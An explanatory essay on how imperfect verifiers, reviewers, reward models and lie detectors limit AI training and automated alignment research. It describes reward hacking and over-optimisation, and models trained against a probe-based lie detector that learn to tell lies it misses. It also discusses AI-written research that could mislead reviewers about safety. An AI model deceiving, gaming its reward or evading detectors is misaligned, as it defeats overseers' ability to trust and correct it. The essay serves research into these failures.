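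Checks can also fail together. About a third of the wrong answers on another maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Suppose that 30% of wrong answers fool a judge 80% of the time and the rest never do, while a right answer passes 90% of the time. A single check then accepts 24% of wrong answers (F) and 90% of right ones (T). A majority vote over a very large number of checks raises these rates to 30% and 100%. If one answer in five is right, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from about 48% to 45%. Iyengar shows that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it increases F by a larger factor than T. The judges met this condition on the maths benchmark but not on GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

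SPLIT accounts for the verifier's errors, but it still needs correct labels for the pilot. These labels are easy to get for maths and programming problems with known answers. A team that wants to use generate-and-check on questions nobody can answer has no such labels, and an estimate from easier questions may not carry over.

### Formal proofs

Formal theorem proving has a nearly perfect verifier. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks that every step follows from the rules. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle verifier because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. Leaving aside bugs in the checker, F is zero, so every accepted proof is correct however small p is. The checker may run out of time on some valid proofs, but the model can then look for another. When an idea succeeds with an oracle in this field, the remaining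 work is mainly engineering, because the available checker is nearly the same as the oracle.

The guarantee covers only the written statement. Suppose an engineer wants proof that a sorting program works and writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The checker will correctly accept a proof that it does, but the program is useless. The engineer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

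F is no longer zero when measured against what the engineer wanted. Searching over many programs makes this worse if the useless ones are easier to find or to prove correct than the useful ones. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement specifies the right thing and whether its assumptions hold for the real system. That is usually far less work than checking a long proof, so the method remains valuable, but the error rate of the whole process includes mistakes in the statement.

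### Alignment research that passes review

Several AI developers hope AI systems will do much of the research on aligning their successors. If people accept work that passes review, this is generate-and-check with reviewers as the verifier. Its ceiling depends on how often the systems produce sound research and how often reviewers approve unsound research.

There is some evidence on the second number, at least for AI reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten papers. Every system missed the same 7 errors, and all the systems struggled with errors of omission. In a similar test by a group at the University of Chicago, the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors. Suppose each unsound paper contains one such error, and a reviewer with this detection rate approves every sound paper. If half of all papers are sound, 78% of approved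 papers are sound, but that falls to 28% if only one in ten papers is sound. These figures are rough, because planted errors may differ from natural ones and the first test didn't measure how often the systems flagged errors that weren't there.

Also, nobody selected the planted errors for their ability to get past the reviewer. Training on reviewers' approval does select for errors that reviewers miss, a central point of *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They argue that the plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything.

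Their argument starts from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many such tasks. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to test substitutes, such as honesty in artificial scenarios, and judge how well the results carry over to real use. If people consistently misjudge this, AI systems trained on their feedback will make mistakes that people don't notice.

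Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons, besides the effect of training on approval, why the AI systems' mistakes would be harder to find. Some errors would be unlike any a human would make, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. The volume of work could overwhelm reviewers, and some arguments may be beyond human understanding. In the formula, F is highest for the work that training favours.

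The accepted papers then have to support one overall judgement about whether the next system is safe, and the problem can arise here even if every paper is sound on its own terms. Suppose the system seems at first equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, with a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 10%. Systems that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine uncertain, correlated evidence.

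Most sciences eventually correct their mistakes, because later experiments fail or products don't work. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment can't rely on this, since developers might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. That works while failures are visible and survivable, as they mostly are today, but it gives less reassurance about the first system whose failures are neither.

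The best reply to the paper came from a reader of its summary on the forum LessWrong, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. The reader argued that people trust delegated work less than their own, so they will discount research they know to be unreliable. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would be lost productivity, and people would have much less false confidence than the paper predicts.

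This is a strong objection, because a low ceiling misleads only people who don't know about it. Someone who knows that 34% of accepted answers are right can discount them accordingly. But the right discount depends on F, and reviewers can't easily measure how many errors they miss. If one paper in ten is sound, and reviewers think they approve 2% of unsound papers but actually approve 10%, they will expect 85% of approved papers to be sound when only 53% are.

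Discounting each paper doesn't fix the problem of shared assumptions either. A sceptical reader who lets each paper raise the odds of safety by only 10% would still be more than 99.99% confident after 100 papers, if they treated the papers as independent. But if all 100 depend on a theory that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the reader's confidence should be about 90%. The reader has to discount the whole collection at once, which requires knowing what the papers have in common.

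Another option is to give AI researchers only tasks with measurable results. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that many areas of alignment research already have such measures. For the rest, he suggests letting models try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting results many times. He also thinks people will be able to follow the work of a system about as capable as they are, though he admits that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. But replication, like repeated voting, does little to correct a mistaken assumption that every copy of the model shares. Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, made a similar objection to Leike's post.

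Partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic chose problems with public benchmarks for a project on automated researchers, so that the result wouldn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. These problems included deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures (2026)* notes that the project covered ten known failures, that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that the results may not extend to open-ended research. A benchmark removes the reviewer's errors from the scoring, but someone still has to judge whether a better score means a safer model, much as the engineer had to judge whether her formal statement matched what she meant.

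Researchers could at least measure how well review works before they depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a body of research while another team, also using AI, tries to find them. They also propose testing non-experts on questions that experts can answer, and testing AI systems on finished research projects too recent to be in their training data. All of these supply the labels that SPLIT needs and ordinary alignment research lacks. Deliberately hidden errors should also give a more realistic false positive rate than randomly planted ones, though they are limited to errors that the people or models hiding them can think of.

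## Reward models: how noiseless simulated raters hid over-optimisation

A reward model scores each answer instead of just accepting or rejecting it as a verifier does, so its errors can make extra attempts harmful rather than just limiting what they can achieve. If a model writes 10,000 answers and the user gets the one with the highest score, that answer may be the one whose score is most inflated. Researchers study this problem mainly with simulated raters, and in 2023 a Stanford-led group found that the problem did not show up when they used a simulated rater that had seemed very good.

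### Training from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model then learns from these choices to score answers, usually on the assumption that the raters are noisily rational. Under this assumption, a rater prefers answer A to answer B 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

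Developers can then use the reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the chatbot writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring answers more often. Researchers usually measure the optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the original chatbot and the optimised one. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

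To see where optimising against a reward model goes wrong, researchers need to know the true quality of very many answers. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), 1,000 comparisons cost about $300 with crowdworkers and $6 with simulated raters. So most studies use a model as the rater, much as robotics researchers simulate the teachers who correct a robot.

### A gold model in place of people

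Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the *gold* model because its scores counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a smaller model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

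They improved at first and then got worse. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward, measured from the starting model, followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes the losses that later overtake them. Both can depend on the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons it was trained on. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and that curve correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

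If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 answers. The last column below shows what would happen if the gold model itself picked the answer, assuming its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | True reward, reward model picks | True reward, gold model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
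| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 4.3 |

The values in the last column can never fall, because the gold model's score is the true reward. A researcher who optimised directly against the oracle would conclude that more optimisation is always better. Gao and colleagues avoided this mistake by using their oracle only to label the data and grade the results.

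The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7.4, where the true reward is 1.36. The true reward falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25, and the whole gain is gone by about 55. These distances aren't comparable with those for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same improvement.

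Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better, and one that scores 8 points above average is on average 4 points better. The true reward rises more slowly than the score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to errors that grow as answers become less like those in the training data. For example, if the longer answer in each training pair is usually the better one, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data.

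Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. In the example above, retraining once, halfway through (measured in d), would raise the true reward at a divergence of 25 from 0.98 to 2.7, if α and β stayed the same. In practice the benefit shrinks with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey also finds that over-optimisation is consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also affects methods that learn from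 comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to these methods, using GPT-4's ratings as a substitute for true quality.

The gold model was still an idealised rater. Its labels were always consistent, and by definition it never rated an answer highly for only looking good. Gao and colleagues had tried sampling labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, which is closer to how people behave, but the results were noisier, so they went back to clean labels.

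### A rater who agreed with people and still misled

AlpacaFarm is a simulator for developing training methods cheaply before running the best ones on human data. To check it, Dubois and colleagues started from a language model with 7 billion parameters. They had both people and simulated raters compare the answers it gave to 10,000 instructions, then trained models on each set of comparisons. They measured quality by the *win rate*, how often raters preferred a model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

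Their simplest simulated rater was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with human raters about 65% of the time, while people agreed with one another about 66% of the time, so by that measure it was about as good as another person.

As optimisation continued, win rates rose and then fell with human raters, but kept rising with GPT-4 as the rater. Dubois and colleagues say this leads to the "false conclusion" that developers can optimise for much longer than they really can. GPT-4's ratings also put the methods in the wrong order. They made choosing the best of 1,024 answers look much better than reinforcement learning, but human raters gave reinforcement learning a win rate of 55%, against 51% for best-of-1,024.

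People often disagree with one another, and with themselves, more or less at random, whereas GPT-4 mostly disagreed with people in a consistent way. The agreement rate had not shown this difference. Dubois and colleagues measured the randomness by comparing one rating with the majority of three others from the same source, and called the average disagreement the rater's variance.

| Rater | Variance | Did win rates eventually fall? |
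|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0.10 | No |
| 13 simulated raters | 0.26 | No |
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |

A reward model can easily learn a consistent preference, even one that differs from what people want. In the experiment that used GPT-4 as the simulated rater, GPT-4 also graded the final answers, so any quirk in its ratings counted as correct. The same problem arises when researchers use the same unit tests to choose programs and to grade them.

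To make the simulation more realistic, Dubois and colleagues assembled 13 raters from three OpenAI models, using different prompts. Two of the prompts told GPT-4 to favour long answers or short ones. They then flipped a random 25% of the training labels. With these changes, the win rate rose and then fell, as it had with human raters.

Randomly flipping labels doesn't change which answer raters prefer on average, but it makes that preference harder to detect. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers this to 60%. That halves the lead over an even split from 20 points to 10, so for close choices like this one, a reward model needs about four times as many comparisons to learn the preference equally well. With the same number of comparisons, the reward model has larger errors, and optimisation exploits them sooner.

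Dubois and colleagues then used best-of-n to test the two changes separately. Thirteen raters without flipped labels produced no fall, but a single GPT-4 prompt with flipped labels seemed to produce one. The effect was strongest with both changes together. Most of the realism therefore came from flipping labels, the crudest part of the simulation.

Noise isn't necessary for over-optimisation, since Gao and colleagues saw it with perfectly clean labels. But their reward models were smaller than the gold model, often by a factor of hundreds, and their experiments drew up to 60,000 answers. AlpacaFarm's reward model had 7 billion parameters, and its experiments stopped at 1,024 answers. The consistent rater probably moved the peak beyond the range that anyone tested rather than removing it, so a developer would see only a rising curve.

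### Where the 25% came from

Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced over-optimisation. This was a sensible way to build a simulator, because they already knew from the human data what it had to reproduce. Measuring the raters' variance would not have been enough. Variance was 0.08 above the human level in the pool with flipped labels and 0.09 below it in the pool without, but only the pool with flipped labels reproduced the over-optimisation seen with human data.

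Researchers testing a new alignment idea have no known effect to tune the noise to. Suppose a team simulates a training scheme that relies on a lie detector nobody has built yet. If the scheme works with 17.5% of the detector's outputs flipped and fails with 25%, the team can't tell from the simulation which rate is realistic. The team can report the noise rate at which the scheme starts to fail, then try to find out how accurate a real detector would be. This would be much more useful than reporting only the result at 25%, even though that rate has become standard.

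Flipping 25% of labels has become something of a standard. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did so on the grounds that human raters often disagree about 25% of the time or more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used AlpacaFarm data with the same noise rate "to more closely model real-world data distributions". But two raters who err independently will usually disagree more often than either errs. If they share the same preferences and each flips 25% of their labels, they disagree 37.5% of the time. For them to disagree 25% of the time, each would have to flip only about 15%, which is less than the 17.5% that produced no over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm. Coste and colleagues put typical human agreement at 60% to 75%, so a flip rate of 25% (62.5% agreement) is plausible but near the pessimistic end.

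Their study also shows why the noise is worth adding. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only random details such as the order of the data. They then repeated the gold-model experiment with three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

Suppose four of the reward models give a bad answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 11, while all five give a good answer 2 points. The bad answer has the higher average, 3 points to 2, but the good answer has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. The good answer also has the higher penalised average, which subtracts half the variance of the scores. The bad answer's variance is 16, so its penalised average is 3 − 8 = −5, while the good answer's is still 2.

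With clean labels and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three methods avoided over-optimisation. With 25% of labels flipped, the simple average over-optimised and the two cautious methods did not. So anyone who tested only with a noiseless rater would have concluded that averaging works, even though it fails once the rater makes mistakes. The cautious methods are also limited, because taking the lowest score only helps if at least one reward model doesn't overrate the bad answer, and five models trained on the same data may well share an error.

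A simulated rater can be realistic and still be a poor one to train on. When people judged the results, the model trained with AlpacaFarm's noisy raters had a win rate of 43%, below the 44% it started from. The model trained with the consistent GPT-4 rater reached 50%, and the one trained on human comparisons reached 55%. The noisy raters were better for finding out which training methods work. The simulator's ranking of 11 models had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. But even the noisy simulator was a poor guide to settings, because the KL penalty that worked best with human comparisons was ten times as large as the one that worked best in simulation.

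### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough

Developers normally check a reward model on *held-out comparisons*, which are pairs that they kept out of its training data. A high score seems reassuring, but it doesn't limit how much harm optimisation can do. Fluri and colleagues state the conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. (*Regret* is the gap between the true reward of the model that training produces and that of the best model it could have produced.)

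Suppose, for example, that one in 10,000 of a chatbot's answers is something strange, such as a page of invented quotations. The true reward for these answers is 0, but the reward model gives them the top score of 1. It scores every other answer correctly, and always below 1. Only about one in 5,000 held-out comparisons includes a strange answer, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99.98%.

Best-of-n returns a strange answer whenever at least one of the n answers is strange. The chance of that is 1% for 100 answers, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.9% for 100,000. Reinforcement learning without a penalty would eventually train the chatbot to give only strange answers. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons stays the same throughout, because those comparisons use answers from the original chatbot. A reward model could meet any accuracy requirement short of perfection and still favour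 a rarer kind of strange answer, which would do the same damage under enough optimisation pressure.

This is distribution shift caused by the training itself. A KL penalty reduces it but doesn't rule it out. A chatbot that gives only strange answers has a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, from the original. If the developers allow a divergence of 4, reinforcement learning could still make about half of the answers strange. Best-of-n with the same divergence would make only about 1.5% of them strange, because it can't increase the frequency of one kind of answer so selectively.

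*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves more generally that, in the worst case, the regret of best-of-n grows at least as fast as ε × √n, ignoring constants and logarithms, until n reaches about 1/ε². Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model's scores on the original model's answers. In the example above, ε is 0.01, so a loss comparable to the whole scale from 0 to 1 is possible by about 10,000 answers. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that best-of-n still looks excellent if the same reward model judges the results. The reward model prefers the chosen answer to a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99.99% for 10,000 answers.

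These are worst cases. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n is as good as any method at winning comparisons if developers choose n well. Choosing n well is hard, because the held-out accuracy doesn't show where the peak is.

A developer can get a guarantee by also asking how well the data cover the answers that the optimised model will give. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that regret, counting the KL penalty, is at most

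(b/2) × C × V.

V is the variance of the reward model's error over the answers in the data, and b is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. C is the largest factor by which optimising the learned reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two could make any answer more common than it is in the data. In the example, C can be as high as 10,000, enough to turn a tiny average error into a large loss. If the developers deliberately collected data in which 10% of the answers were strange, C for those answers would be at most 10. The error would also show up in the test, since about 18% of the pairs would contain exactly one strange answer.

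*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that training can miss the best model even with unlimited comparisons, if they all use answers from the original model. A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so fitting it to these comparisons produces an approximation suited to the original model's answers. After the first training step changes those answers, a different approximation would be better.

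### Better reward models and better chatbots

The evidence that a more accurate reward model produces a better chatbot is weak. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different results.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark for reward models and found that a low score roughly predicted poor results. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good chatbots. The match between the reward model and the chatbot mattered more than the score. Results dropped significantly when the reward model started from a different base model than the chatbot, or when it had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used to train the chatbot. When the base models differed, even the top-scoring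 reward models often failed to improve the chatbot.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this. Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model puts answers in the right order, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. The order is perfect, but training is very slow because the best answer earns almost the same reward as the worst. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

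They tested this with a gold reward model and a chatbot of 2.8 billion parameters. One of the rewards they trained the chatbot on was the gold reward with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. The table compares this reward with the gold reward and two ordinary reward models, one trained on the chatbot's own answers and the other on answers from a public dataset.

| Reward used in training | Variance of scores | Accuracy, chatbot's own answers | Accuracy, dataset answers |
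|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from chatbot's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold reward improved the chatbot much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the gold reward itself did. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the chatbot's own answers did badly and tended to cause reward hacking.

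The score a method reaches with a perfect rater isn't always the highest it can reach. With a limited training budget, an imperfect rater can lead to a higher score, and an idea that fails with the oracle may be worth retrying with more widely spaced scores. This problem is specific to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that always gets the order right is the best possible.

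The amount of data also determines how far developers can safely optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

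Aouad and colleagues' theory says to stop optimising when the KL divergence reaches about ln(p × M), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of them relevant to a typical prompt (in the theory, the chance that any given answer is a candidate for the prompt). If p is 1%, this is about 1.8 for 600 comparisons and 8.0 for 300,000, which for best-of-n means roughly 15 answers and 8,000. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises the theory's upper limit on the true reward by only about 84%. The constants are rough, and Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human raters or by training a chatbot.

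They also ran the experiment with noisy labels, drawing each one at random according to the gold model's scores, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones. They found the same slow growth, with a slightly looser fit, and attribute this to random noise averaging out as comparisons accumulate. If so, the 25% label noise that produced over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm is specific to a data set of about 10,000 comparisons, and a larger one could tolerate more noise.

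Consistent errors don't average out. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Some of that extra length was probably useful. But if raters favour length for its own sake, more comparisons will teach the reward model to favour it more reliably, and flipping labels at random won't reveal the mistake.

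## Lie detectors used in training: how accurate is accurate enough

Raters who miss a lie may prefer it to the truth, and a chatbot trained on their choices can learn to lie. One proposed remedy is to give the raters a lie detector. With a perfect detector, no lie would earn a reward, so researchers would learn almost nothing from testing this idea with an oracle. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, instead trained language models with a real detector, set to catch different shares of lies. With one common training method, the models stayed mostly honest as long as the detector caught more than about three quarters of the lies in the training data. When it caught fewer, they lied in over 85% of their replies.

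### A detector that decides who checks

The experiments use DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples that the researchers generated with AI models. Each example has background facts for an AI assistant, a user's question and two possible replies, one truthful and one deceptive. A reply counts as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it. In one example, the assistant runs an app that has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply admits the mistake and the deceptive one denies it.

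The detector is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes a reply and estimates the probability that the reply is a lie. Cundy and Gleave trained it on the 5% of examples for which they had true labels, then used it to check the replies in the main training set. Flagged replies went to a careful, expensive rater who dislikes lies, and the rest went to a cheap rater who is fooled by them.

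A fixed rule simulated both raters, giving 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 point to a truthful reply and −1 to a lie it caught. The usual noisily rational formula turned these points into choices, so the raters preferred a missed lie to a truthful reply 73% of the time, and a caught lie to a truthful reply about 12% of the time. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, because the model's best strategy is still to tell lies that the detector misses.

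Cundy and Gleave varied the true positive rate (the share of lies caught) by changing the score at which the detector flags a reply, rather than by flipping its outputs at random. The missed lies were therefore the ones this detector scored as most honest, which gave the models a consistent weakness to learn.

### What happened as detection fell

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight replies to each question and learns from the reward model's scores for them. This is *on-policy* training, meaning that the model learns from its own current output. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is *off-policy*, because the model learns from fixed pairs of replies in the dataset instead of generating its own.

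As the detection rate fell, deception rose abruptly with GRPO but smoothly with DPO, where it stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the training data | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The main model, Llama with 8 billion parameters, gave deceptive replies to 22% of the questions before this training. Two of the three trained models were therefore more honest than the original.

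The position of the jump is approximate. The paper puts it at about 75%, 70% and 60% in different passages, and it moved when the researchers changed the reward model. With a stronger reward model, which learned directly from the points and so from whether each lie had been caught, the chatbot became honest only when the detection rate was above about 75%. With the ordinary reward model, the threshold was about 60%. A more capable reward model may therefore need a more accurate detector, because it learns the detector's weaknesses from fewer examples.

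The KL penalty, which limits how far training can move the model from its starting point, made a large difference near the jump. At about 70% detection, models trained with a weak penalty told undetected lies in around 90% of replies, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. At about 90% detection the penalty had much less effect, and for models trained with DPO it had no significant effect.

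A higher detection rate also means more false alarms. This detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful replies, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. Catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10%. Among 58,500 truthful replies, roughly the number in the main training set, those settings would needlessly send about 59, 585 and over 5,850 to the expensive rater. A developer trying to save money on ratings could easily choose the cheapest setting, which is in the range where GRPO can produce a model that lies.

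### Why the break-even point is misleading

A simple calculation suggests that a much weaker detector would be enough. Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies at random, whatever the model writes. A lie then earns 2 points with probability 1 − t and −1 with probability t, which averages

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Cundy and Gleave use this average in an appendix. We add a comparison with the 1 point for a truthful reply, which shows that honesty scores higher whenever t is above one third.

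The same formula shows why a developer might want the detector. Suppose one in ten of 120,000 replies is a lie, and a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of the remaining lies while wrongly flagging 5% of truthful replies. The scheme needs about 18,000 careful ratings, including those used to find the 300 lies, and a lie earns −0.4 points on average. Using the same number of ratings on randomly chosen replies would catch only 15% of lies, and a lie would earn 1.55 points on average, more than a truthful reply.

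The models nevertheless became deceptive at detection rates far above one third. At 75%, a lie from the dataset earns −0.25 points on average, but a model can learn to tell the lies that the detector misses. Lying earns more than honesty if the detector catches fewer than a third of the lies that the model tells *after* training, however many it catches in the dataset. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector used in training missed almost all of the deceptive models' lies, so those lies earned close to 2 points on average.

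The next table shows roughly how many undetected lies training could select from. It assumes that each of the 58,500 lies in the main training set has an independent chance of escaping detection. The figures are illustrative arithmetic, not results from the paper.

| Lies caught | Average points for a random lie | Chance that at least one of eight lies escapes | Missed lies in the training data |
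|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 29,250 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 90% | 14,625 |
| 90% | −0.70 | 57% | 5,850 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 8% | 585 |

At 75% detection, a model that writes eight lies in answer to one question will usually write at least one that the detector misses. GRPO can then make that lie more likely, provided the reward model recognises it. The reward model learns to recognise such lies from the missed lies in its training data, which are much rarer at high detection rates. The stronger reward model recognised about 55% of missed lies at 70% detection, but only about 35% at 88%. Over the same range, the share of deceptive replies fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's weakness explains the whole drop.

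DPO gives the model much less opportunity to find lies that the detector misses, because the model sees only one lie per question, which it didn't write. When the detector catches 75% of lies, raters prefer the lie in about 27% of comparisons, counting both caught and missed lies. A model that copied the raters' overall preference would lie about that often, and the DPO models were fairly close to this pattern.

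Raising the penalty for a caught lie would lower the break-even detection rate, but it wouldn't solve the problem. With a penalty of 8 points instead of 1, a lie earns 2 − 10t points on average, where t is the fraction of lies caught, so honesty earns more once detection exceeds 10%. But a model whose lies are never caught still earns 2 points per lie, whatever the penalty. This is a form of over-optimisation, and a threshold that ignores it can be off by a factor of two or more.

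Cundy and Gleave's threshold won't carry over exactly to other settings. They used one dataset, models of at most 8 billion parameters and raters that followed a fixed rule. The training and test examples also came from the same source. Cundy and Gleave expect detection, exploration and the KL penalty to matter elsewhere too, but they expect the exact position of the jump to depend on the data.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

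In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the scheme on Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They confirmed that high detection rates lead to mostly honest models at larger sizes, though this is not an independent replication, since Cundy and Gleave are among the researchers.

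The main result is about *undetected deception*, the share of all replies that are deceptive and go unflagged. When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. It clearly fell with model size when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, but the trend was less certain below that.

The 14% is well above the detector's 1% miss rate, but the two figures measure different things. To compare all the models fairly, the researchers counted a lie as detected only if the detector scored it above 99.9%, a stricter standard than some detectors used in training. Some of the lying also carried over from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. And GPT-4o, which judged whether replies were deceptive, agreed with human labels only 86% of the time. So the 14% doesn't measure how often training taught the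 model to evade detection, but it does show that a 99% detection rate can leave a good deal of deception behind.

Chatbot size had opposing effects on honesty. At detection rates of 80% or less, the reward models of larger chatbots more accurately learned the cheap rater's preference for lies the detector missed, which encourages deception. But larger chatbots also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and their detectors were generally more accurate. The improvement in honesty therefore came from other parts of the system, despite the reward models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept the KL divergence close to 0.15, so the result may not hold for training that moves a model much further from its starting point.

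The scheme worked less well when the detector was trained on a different dataset. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful replies from Llama. Hollinsworth and colleagues report in a summary of the work that detectors trained on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen, the share wrongly flagged rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. The careful rater then has to read about half of all truthful replies, and most of the savings disappear.

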